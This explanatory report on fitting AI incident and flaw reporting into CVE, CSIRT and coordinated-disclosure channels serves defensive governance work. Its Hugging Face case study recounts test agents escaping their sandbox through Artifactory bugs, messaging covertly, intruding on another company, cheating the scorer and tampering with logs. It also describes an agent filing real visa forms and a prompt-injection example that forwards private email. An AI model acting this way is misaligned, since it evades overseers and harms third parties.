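# How AI incident reporting should work with CVE, CSIRTs and coordinated vulnerability disclosure

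## The security channels and the AI programmes beside them

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with AI systems so that other people can learn from them. Some organisations now keep searchable public databases, one circulates anonymised reports within a closed group, and companies that sell AI systems take reports about their own products. Computer security has had its own arrangements for much longer, including a public naming system for software weaknesses, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and teams that respond to break-ins. It also has a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds a weakness tells the product's maker privately and the two agree on when to publish.

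The security channels and the AI programmes overlap. An AI model runs on ordinary software with ordinary bugs. Some failures of the model itself also resemble security weaknesses, while others look nothing like them, such as a transcription tool putting a false statement in a patient's medical record. So anyone reporting an AI problem has to work out where to send it, and the people who run the channels have to decide who names a problem, who rates it, and how to link records across databases. Much of this depends on how the security system already works.

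AI is also used to find bugs in other people's software. A bug that an AI model finds in a web browser is an ordinary browser bug, and the ordinary channels can handle it. The harder questions arise when the problem is in the AI system itself.

### One bug, from finder to database

Suppose a researcher discovers that a file-transfer program shows other customers' files to anyone who logs in with a malformed user name. This is a vulnerability under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which define one as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

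The researcher, now a reporter, writes to the supplier, the company that makes the program. The CERT Coordination Center describes what follows as a loop in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). Someone who knows about a vulnerability keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". The supplier's job is to confirm the bug, write a fix and ship it. Until then, both sides usually keep quiet for an agreed period called an embargo. Customers still have to install the fix after it ships.

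Many suppliers handle vulnerability reports badly. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University often encounters companies too new to have a security response team, and equipment makers that are strong in safety engineering but have only recently connected their products to a network. When a supplier doesn't answer, or when many companies' products contain the same faulty code, the reporter can turn to a coordinator. CERT/CC has been one since 1988. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities that threaten critical infrastructure, and takes reports through VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC's parent institute hosts.

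A coordinator mostly contributes contacts and a timetable. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* sets out five steps. CISA collects and validates the report, analyses the risk with the supplier, works with the supplier on a patch, gives users time to apply it, and then publishes. If the supplier is unresponsive or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, even if there is no patch.

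The bug also needs a CVE ID, a label such as CVE-2024-10109, made of a year and a number, that lets suppliers, customers and makers of scanning tools be sure they mean the same bug. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these IDs, each within a stated scope. Many suppliers are CNAs for their own products, so the file-transfer company may well assign the ID for its own bug. The CVE Program gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign an ID. If the bug is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the body that oversees it must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, that body directs another CNA to assign the ID, often a CNA of last resort such as CISA or MITRE, the US nonprofit that runs the CVE list on CISA's behalf.

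The CNA must give the ID to the reporter and publish a CVE Record within 72 hours of making the ID public. The record must identify at least one product and specify the vulnerability's type or cause, preferably using a term from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. The CVE Program imposes no disclosure policy of its own, so assigning an ID and negotiating a vulnerability's publication are separate services, even where one organisation provides both.

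The last of these is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The NVD lists every CVE and used to aim to add details to all of them, chiefly a severity score and a list of affected products, but it now does this only for some. NIST (2026) explained in April that CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff fell behind even though they worked through nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the groups that still get these details: vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those already exploited, those that affect US federal systems, and those in software that the government classes as critical. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied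 one.

The NVD entry for the file-transfer bug will therefore probably contain little beyond what the CNA wrote, unless attackers start using the bug or a federal agency runs the program. Users can email NIST to ask for more. NIST used to review CNA records routinely, but a careless one may now go unchecked, which matters for AI products if their suppliers are new to writing these records.

The rest of the chain is also under strain. The CVE list nearly lost its US government funding in 2025, as O'Flaherty (2026) recounts in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, and critics complained that so much depended on a single point of failure. CISA has since proposed reforms to governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records, mainly because of rising volume. The list had taken in more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and Abdullahi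 (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, put the total above 100,000 by 18 November. The two counts may not cover quite the same thing, but by either measure the system is busier than ever. O'Flaherty attributes the growth to AI-assisted research, in which AI helps find bugs. Any proposal to report AI flaws through the same system has to account for its existing load.

### Handling an incident is a different job

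A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) responds to events, such as an intrusion into a hospital's network. The team works out which machines the intruder reached, cuts off access, preserves evidence, helps restore service and warns others who may be attacked next. Large organisations have their own teams, and many countries have a national one. The CSIRT works for the victim, often under time pressure, and much of what it learns stays confidential because it describes the victim's own systems. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, by contrast, concerns a product that thousands of organisations may use. The supplier has to act, and the process is supposed to end in publication.

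The same people often handle both incidents and vulnerabilities, which is one reason outsiders confuse the two. The CVE Program lists national CSIRTs among the typical CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities. Suppliers' product security incident response teams (PSIRTs) spend much of their time on vulnerability reports, despite their name.

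An organisation can have a security incident even when people disagree about whether the software involved has a vulnerability. This happened with Ray, a framework for running AI workloads across many machines. One of its interfaces accepted jobs without checking that the sender had permission. People disputed whether this was a vulnerability or a feature, so security scans left it out. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that over seven months unknown attackers stole sensitive information and used other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. A CSIRT could have helped each affected organisation evict the intruders, but that would not have settled whether Ray had a vulnerability, so other organisations' scans would still have missed the problem.

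An incident can also happen without a vulnerability. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form on a State Department website when the practice copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. On that account, a CNA would have no vulnerable product to name, but other developers would still want to know about the incident. Anthropic told the government directly, and a White House task force has since put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for AI developers to report such events.

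The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an association of AI developers, uses "incident reporting" only for formal notification to a government authority and calls the continuing exchange of safety knowledge "information sharing". By that definition, most of the AI programmes below do information sharing, whatever they are called.

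### What the AI programmes take in and publish

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 to give AI a record of past accidents like aviation's. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it, as McGregor (2026) told a NIST workshop in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026. A report is usually a news article or an official statement, and several reports may concern one numbered incident. The database is public, and its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached incident 1697 by September 2026. Among the newest entries were a police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, and an AI scribe that wrote a false claim of drug use into an Australian patient's notes. Neither is the kind of case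 a CNA handles. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of a project that classifies the database's contents, warns of sampling bias because submission is voluntary, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often AI does harm.

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute as well. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) concludes that, after eight years, they haven't done so on the scale intended, largely because a plaintiff may be able to use a company's record of the harm its product did as evidence against it.

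The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, borrows more from CVE. AVID began with two kinds of record. A "vulnerability" describes a way in which AI systems fail, and a "report" documents one example of it, with evidence. AVID defines "vulnerability" more broadly than the CVE Program does, because it includes unintentional failures with no attacker, down to the particular model and dataset. AVID rebuilt its site in 2026 and plans to issue a release every week or two. So far the rebuilt database contains reports but no new vulnerability records. The reports range from an "issue", which rests on a handful of samples, to a "detection", a measurement that crosses a critical threshold. The first entries listed for 2026 are existing CVEs under new numbers, including CVE-2024-10109, an authorisation bug in AnythingLLM. A reader who sees only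 the AVID number has to open the entry to learn that the bug already had a CVE number.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) keeps a public repository with a similar purpose to the AI Incident Database. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026), a paper that compares reporting forms, found that AIAAIC had a form in place. The form has ten fields and accepts hazards (conditions that could lead to harm), vulnerabilities and incidents involving any AI system.

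The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that tracks AI incidents and hazards in the news. A commercial service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm has occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and everything else. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the yield as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that returns to the news may be counted twice. The monitor was live in September 2026, though the OECD still labelled it a beta. It is meant to show policymakers trends. People can't yet submit a problem directly, but the OECD is developing a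 way to do so.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, by contrast, is based on the idea that organisations will disclose more to a smaller audience. MITRE (2024) launched it on 2 October 2024 after work with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an account of an attack or accident involving an AI system. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group, whose members receive protected, anonymised data about others' incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes this as trading an incident for membership. The scheme uses STIX 2.1, a standard format that security teams already use to pass threat information between machines. Colter and colleagues liken the scheme both to CVE and to ASIAS, MITRE's data-sharing programme for aviation safety. The comparison with ASIAS fits better,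 since CVE exists to make its records public.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the scheme is used, because the data goes to members. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) announced plans to speed it up and to develop verifiable reports of AI vulnerabilities with the AI working groups of CVE and CWE. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still listed a MITRE form, which had 53 fields and was the longest in their comparison. The listing is evidence that the scheme still accepted reports, but not that it received many.

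AI suppliers also have their own reporting channels. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, both of which run reporting programmes for other companies, and Google runs its own reward programme for AI. A programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. These channels reach the people who can change the product, but each covers only its own company's systems, and it takes some effort to learn what each accepts. Google defines four categories of prompt attack (input written to make a model misbehave) and accepts three of them, while OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

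### One problem, a dozen forms

A researcher might hide a sentence in a web page and find that it makes AI assistants from three companies forward a user's private email to a stranger. As far as she knows, nobody has been harmed yet. Each company has its own reporting programme, but she can't rely on any of them to tell the other two. CERT/CC could coordinate among all three, but she may not think to ask, since Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew even less about the security coordinators than about the developers' own channels. She could submit the reproducible details to AVID. MITRE's scheme is for incidents, and the AI Incident Database is for harms and near harms, so a test on her own account may not qualify.

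The dozen forms in that comparison are only part of the field. McGregor counted roughly five bodies that deal with vulnerability databases, 23 in incident reporting, seven in AI and algorithmic incidents and 19 industry groups that share threat information, with more in online safety and consumer protection. Someone who finds a fault in one AI assistant could spend a day filling in forms and still miss a company whose assistant has the same fault. They must first decide whether the fault is a vulnerability, a hazard or an incident, because that determines which forms they can use.

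## Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident: what each channel should record

The terms "vulnerability", "flaw", "hazard" and "incident" don't have settled meanings. Security specialists and AI researchers define some of them differently, and at least three versions of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability are in circulation. One channel can therefore accept a report that is out of scope for another channel using the same word.

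### What each definition covers

The CVE Program's current definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit. It also covers, more broadly, "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Under another rule, a CNA shouldn't count a behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system less available.

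Other wordings are still in use. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation assigns CVE IDs for software around the Erlang programming language. Its *CVE criteria* quote as official a definition that covers only weaknesses in "the computational logic found in software and hardware components". For ordinary software, the choice of wording probably makes little difference. But a language model can misbehave because of what it learned in training, even when none of its code is faulty. That is easier to describe as a behaviour that violates a policy than as a weakness in computational logic.

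*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) used another definition of a vulnerability, as a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component. The paper pointed out that many serious reports of bias in AI systems don't fit this definition, and proposed the term "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent means the model's stated purpose and intended uses, and scope means the limits of what it is for. The developer or deployer sets out both, ideally in an extended model card, a document that describes the model.

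This gives a reporter something definite to test against, but the supplier sets the standard. A company that promises little will have few flaws under this definition, and one that publishes no model card leaves the reporter with nothing to cite. The word "unexpected" is also a problem, because a company could admit in the model card that its model works badly for older users and then argue that everyone should have expected it. To address some of these problems, Cattell and colleagues would widen a model's scope to include common uses that its developer hadn't foreseen, and have an independent panel settle disputes.

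Longpre and colleagues also use "flaw", but their definition closely follows the broader part of the CVE Program's. It refers to a policy on safety, security or "other undesirable effects" of using the system, instead of a security policy. A flaw under this definition doesn't have to surprise anyone, and a supplier can't avoid having flaws by leaving its policy unwritten. But somebody must decide what the unwritten policy is. CNAs already make that judgement about security, where most people agree that a stranger shouldn't be able to read your files, but people agree much less about how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion.

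The same paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". This describes usage fairly, but it doesn't help sort reports, because asking reporters which of the two they had found would only reveal their profession.

The shared wording also omits the product and someone who could exploit it, both of which a CVE Record depends on. A password left on a public web page may well lead to an incident, so it meets the paper's definition of a vulnerability, but there is no product to patch or for a CNA to name. It is more useful to keep "vulnerability" for an exploitable weakness in a product and "hazard" for any dangerous condition, with or without an attacker. The password is then a hazard and should be reported to its owner.

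Everyone agrees that an "incident" requires something to have happened, but definitions differ on what. Longpre and colleagues count events that resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, while the OECD's monitor requires harm. The visa forms that Anthropic's model filed, which nobody processed, would be an incident under Longpre and colleagues' definition but arguably only a hazard under the OECD's. Two databases using these different definitions could therefore publish different totals even if both applied their rules correctly.

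### Why the records don't match one to one

A CNA should assign a separate CVE ID to each bug that a supplier can fix separately. If twenty products contain the same faulty code, they share one ID. Two conditions that cause trouble only in combination also get a single ID. An incident database records events, though the AI Incident Database groups a later case with an earlier incident, as a "variant", if the causes, the harms and the AI system are the same. There is therefore no reason to expect the number of CVE IDs to match the number of incidents.

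One vulnerability can lead to many incidents, as when attackers used the open interface in Ray against one organisation after another. An incident can also involve several vulnerabilities, because an intruder often needs one to get in and another to take control. Some incidents, such as the one with the visa forms, involve none. An incident record therefore needs a field for a list of CVE IDs that can be left empty.

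### Sorting by who can act

The most practical way to divide the work is to ask what each recipient can do with a report.

An exploitable defect should go to the supplier through coordinated disclosure, because the supplier can fix it, and should receive a CVE ID so that users know which versions to replace. The CVE record doesn't need to name anyone who was attacked.

A CSIRT can get an intruder out, so a live intrusion should go to one, privately.

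An AI incident database is for learning from what happened elsewhere, not for fixing anything. Its readers might include a hospital considering an AI scribe or a regulator looking for a pattern. They need to know who was harmed, what the system was doing at the time and how far people relied on it.

Reports of unsafe model behaviour should go to the model's developer, who can retrain the model, restrict its tools or change its safeguards. A copy should go to an AI flaw database such as AVID, because other developers' models may behave the same way. The report should include details that rarely matter for ordinary software, such as the model's instructions, which safeguards were on and how often the behaviour occurs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave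 the rest to a free-text box.

The same approach separates flaws in AI products from flaws that AI finds in other software. A browser bug that a model finds goes to the browser's maker like any other. A second report, about the model, is needed only if the model did something it shouldn't have while finding the bug, such as attacking a live system without permission.

Reporters don't have to make these distinctions, which would be too much to expect of them, particularly in the first hours of a crisis. The distinctions apply to the records eventually created from a report, and one report can lead to several records.

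### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never intended to release, could attack computer systems. Both ran as agents, meaning that they could take many steps on their own using software tools. They ran in a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

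The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory to get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In its August technical report, OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

Earlier, in May, agents had begun leaving messages for one another in Artifactory. This required no vulnerability, because they used a login that OpenAI had given them. In late June they exploited a vulnerability and gained administrator rights. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July, reported the vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later the agents regained internet access through a different vulnerability.

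These few days are the best argument for recording a model's behaviour separately. The vulnerability report went promptly to the right company, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped that the agents had built themselves a message board, or why that mattered. They would not have learned this from even a perfect CVE Record for the June bug. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It has also concluded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan.

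Responding to the intrusion was a separate job. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realised that they were probably looking at the same event. They could not have made that connection through a public database, because the clue was a set of secret credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced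 its role on 21 July.

By the division above, the event should have produced at least six kinds of record. Most of them exist in some form.

| Part of the event | Record it should produce | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in Artifactory | A CVE Record for each | JFrog published several on 27 July |
| Weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing | A report to Hugging Face, and CVE Records if other people run the same code | Hugging Face fixed them; its notice of 16 July gives no CVE ID |
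| The intrusion | Private response files at both companies | Public accounts from both companies |
| Credentials exposed on the internet | Private warnings to the owners and services | OpenAI said it was notifying the services |
| The harm and its circumstances | An entry in each AI incident database | One entry in the AI Incident Database, three in the OECD's monitor |
| The agents' behaviour | A flaw record at OpenAI and a copy in a shared database | Two long published reports, neither of them a database entry |

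MITRE's sharing scheme may have a record too, but only its members would see it.

The CVE Records are the tidiest part. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in Artifactory's release notes. Other databases then picked up the CVE numbers, as intended. The US National Vulnerability Database lists one of the Artifactory bugs published that day (NVD, *CVE-2026-66014 Detail*), and by 31 July the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre had an entry for another (NCSC, *CVE-2026-65923*, 2026).

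It is much harder to tell which of these bugs mattered in the break-in. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that neither JFrog nor OpenAI had confirmed whether the newly published vulnerabilities were the ones the agents exploited. OpenAI's technical report links CVE-2026-66384 to a flaw its agents used, but they used it against OpenAI's own systems, in activity that did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

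JFrog's *Potential server-side request forgery in Artifactory Ansible repository handling* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-65923, credits a person at OpenAI as the finder and doesn't mention the break-in. CISA added a note on the day of publication listing the bug's exploitation status as "none". If the agents did use this bug, the note was wrong, and an Artifactory customer deciding how urgently to update had no way to know that.

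JFrog presented the event mainly as a discovery of vulnerabilities. Its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines" (a zero-day is a vulnerability that the supplier doesn't yet know about). That is a reasonable account of Artifactory, and JFrog did fix its product. But the same models had also broken out of a test and attacked another company. The CVE Records cover the flaws the models found but not the flaw in the models themselves.

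It wouldn't make sense to record the second role in CVE either. CNAs shouldn't assign CVE IDs to products that were never publicly available, which rules out the internal research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test, so the tested system differed somewhat from the product customers use.

The best evidence about the behaviour comes from researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whom OpenAI allowed to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,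 2026), by one of the investigators, adds that the agents had a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A developer trying to prevent a repeat would want to know this, because repairing Artifactory does not make a model less willing to deceive a scorer.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July. For the warning signs in May and June, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such behaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing the work or at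 least reviewing it. Such a log would be close to the flaw record that this event lacks.

The two incident databases handled the event very differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* collects 12 reports under one number, with dated notes from an editor. It names OpenAI as the developer and deployer, and lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed. In late November the page had no CVE ID, so a reader who runs Artifactory couldn't use it to find the fix. The same database's *AI agent system developers* page shows that break-outs by Anthropic's models during tests have separate numbers. This is sensible because the victims were different, but no single entry covers the behaviour the incidents have in common.

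The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the break-in, with software-written summaries. The earliest, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July and says that no customer data was stolen. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated a week later, adds four more platforms and says that data was removed. OpenAI's August report specifies that the agents downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. Anyone who read only the 21 July entry would have wrongly believed that no customer data was stolen.

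The August entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), combines the OpenAI case with others involving Meta and Anthropic. A researcher who counted entries would count the Hugging Face break-in up to three times. This may be tolerable in a tool that shows trends in news coverage, but the human-edited entry is clearly a better record of what happened to Hugging Face.

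### Two cases with no intruder

Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. Nobody has attacked the model, it gives no one extra access, and it keeps running normally. However serious the problem is, it has no security impact, so it gets no CVE ID and a CSIRT has nothing to do. An applicant who hid instructions in a CV to raise their own ranking would be an attacker, but whether such tricks can qualify for a CVE ID is a separate question.

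The bias is a flaw under Longpre and colleagues' definition because it violates at least an implicit policy on the system's effects. Whether it is a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition depends partly on what the supplier wrote about the model's purpose. The report should go to the supplier and to an AI flaw database. If the employer has already rejected real applicants because of the rankings, that is also an incident, and its record should include the employer and the affected group.

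One rejected applicant isn't enough to prove the flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. All filters miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands may not change much. For the hiring model, a useful report would compare many similar applicants and give the error rates for each group. Even then, a supplier may reject a valid complaint on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check, or an honest reporter may have drawn a misleading sample. An independent panel would be most useful for these disputes, which the CVE Program's dispute procedure wasn't designed to settle.

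Suppose a chatbot tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together when they aren't. A single reply like this may be enough to justify a report. Cattell and colleagues allow for mistakes that a developer would consider unacceptable even once, and dangerous medical advice could reasonably count as one. The user should send the developer the exact wording and, if she can find it, the model version. If she took the medicines and fell ill, the case also belongs in an AI incident database.

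Google and OpenAI both take reports of harmful content separately from security reports. This works well enough when the cause is obvious. But users see only the reply, so they can't tell whether the model got the answer wrong or followed an instruction planted in a web page it read, and they may not know which form to use. The developer has the logs, so it should check the cause and also open a security report if the reply came from a planted instruction.

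## Which AI flaws qualify for a CVE ID, and who assigns it

When a developer confirms that a planted instruction caused a bad reply, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must decide whether the flaw should have a CVE ID. The CVE Program's current rules for CNAs, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026 and have no separate chapter on AI. Under these rules, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and AI and machine learning are among the examples listed. A flaw in a chatbot therefore has to pass the same tests as a flaw in a file-transfer program.

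### Is it a vulnerability?

The first test is whether the flaw has a security impact. Insecure default settings usually count as vulnerabilities, and a CNA should treat one as such if it gives an attacker direct access or behaves in a way users wouldn't expect from the documentation. This seems to cover Ray, the framework whose interface accepted jobs without checking the sender's permission. But a CNA may decide otherwise if a default is consistently well documented and widely known, so a supplier that had clearly warned users could still argue that the behaviour was a feature. The CVE Program added to this guidance in version 4.2.0 and expects such decisions to be disputed more than most.

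Some security tools detect attacks or make them harder without removing the underlying weakness. These tools aren't expected to be perfect, so getting past one usually isn't a vulnerability. The exceptions are when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or when there is a specific bug in its implementation. This rule probably applies to most jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse.

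If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but there is no such rule for when the supplier decides that it doesn't have one. A CNA that has made a reasonable effort and still can't tell whether a flaw is a vulnerability should assign an ID, so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name.

The range of flaws that qualify for a CVE ID can also grow. People used to tolerate products that send data unencrypted, but attitudes changed, and CNAs have assigned IDs for this flaw. They might eventually do the same for email assistants that follow any instruction they read.

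### Is it in a product, and does anyone else need to know?

Many people use AI models through a hosted service, where the supplier runs the software and customers install nothing. CNAs can assign CVE IDs to flaws in these services. The CVE Record must have the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every known affected product is hosted, and must not have it otherwise. If a hosted model changes without getting a new version number, the record can identify the affected product by date instead.

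An ID is less useful when the supplier can fix the flaw for everyone at once. The CVE Program recommends publishing such a flaw, with an ID, if it could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess a risk. Otherwise the supplier can choose whether to publish it. A CNA must not assign an ID to a flaw that nobody plans to make public, so a company that quietly fixes its assistant leaves no CVE Record.

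Suppose a flaw in a hosted assistant let one customer see another's files for a month. Customers have no patch to install, but they need to work out what leaked, so the supplier should publish a CVE record. This is only a recommendation, and outsiders can't easily tell when a supplier has ignored it.

### One ID or many?

Products that share faulty code share a CVE ID. AI applications may instead share a model, and a different rule covers products that rely on another product's functions. If those functions can be used securely, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own ID. Otherwise, one ID covers all the products.

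Suppose fifty companies build assistants on the same model, and all fifty assistants obey instructions hidden in web pages. If the companies could have prevented this, for example by keeping the model away from private data while it reads untrusted pages, the flaw is in each assistant and there should be fifty IDs. If nothing they did could have made the model safe to use, there should be one ID, presumably for the model. Which case describes prompt injection is debatable, but a CNA that is unsure whether the model can be used securely should assign separate IDs.

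The test of whether two flaws can be fixed separately is harder to apply when the fix is retraining. A programmer can usually repair one bug with one change, but a developer who retrains a model may remove several bad behaviours, partly remove another and never know exactly why. A CNA that can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should use a single ID, so records about models could end up broad and vague.

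The CVE Program is otherwise pushing for narrower records. One CNA had been grouping several vulnerabilities in a single record, citing rising volumes as a reason. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August, participants worried that this would disrupt security tools that need to tell vulnerabilities apart. In September the board set out to require one vulnerability per ID, which had been only a recommendation.

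### Who gets to decide

The supplier's CNA usually gets the first chance to assign an ID, but version 4.2.0 adds the condition that it must offer a way to request one without terms that restrict assigning the ID or publishing the record. A CNA that takes requests only through a bug bounty with a strict secrecy clause effectively gives up its first chance, and the reporter can go to another CNA. This could matter for AI because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI take vulnerability reports through bounty platforms.

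If the supplier's CNA refuses to assign an ID to a private flaw because it says the flaw isn't a vulnerability, the reporter has to open a dispute. When the flaw is already public, the CNA's Root, the body that oversees it, reviews the refusal without a dispute and has 72 hours to redirect the request. A reporter who has published may therefore get a faster answer than one who hasn't, which is an unfortunate incentive in a system that is supposed to encourage private reporting.

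A redirected request often goes to a CNA of last resort. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers AI, among other technologies, and CISA acts as a CNA of last resort through the same programme. But a CNA of last resort may save effort by not notifying suppliers that aren't CNAs, and it doesn't have to publish an advisory.

These CNAs also face more cases in which nobody is clearly responsible. At the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI-enabled bug-finding, Daniel Larson of CISA described AI tools finding flaws in abandoned projects and in components embedded in other software. An open model that an anonymous user uploaded and many companies adapted would pose much the same problem.

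The parties to a dispute first talk to each other and then follow a formal procedure. A record can stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. In October 2025, CVE Board members disagreed about whether a panel should settle such cases for good or readers should see both sides. For AI flaws, showing both sides seems more useful, at least until there is more agreement about what qualifies. A refusal by one CNA isn't always final. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which one CNA didn't consider a reported issue a vulnerability, but a second CNA did and eventually published the record.

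There were more than 530 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) by August 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). A few specialise in AI, including HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems and became a CNA in December 2023 (HiddenLayer, 2023). It can assign IDs for its own products and for other companies' software if no other CNA covers it.

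In April 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reported that CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik wanted AI companies to be better represented in the CVE Program, and that an official at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, considered Anthropic a potential CNA. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has since become one.

An AI company can be a CNA in two roles, supplier and researcher. As a supplier, it decides first whether a flaw in its own products gets a CVE ID. As a researcher, it assigns IDs to bugs that its models find in other people's software, but this role gives it no authority over complaints about its own chatbot.

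### Six flaws, from easy to hard

| Flaw | CVE ID? | Product the record would name |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of a model file | Usually | The framework that loads the file |
| Prompt injection that exposes private data | Usually | The application |
| Poisoned weights | Possibly | The altered model |
| Model extraction | Rarely | The service, if it has a specific bug |
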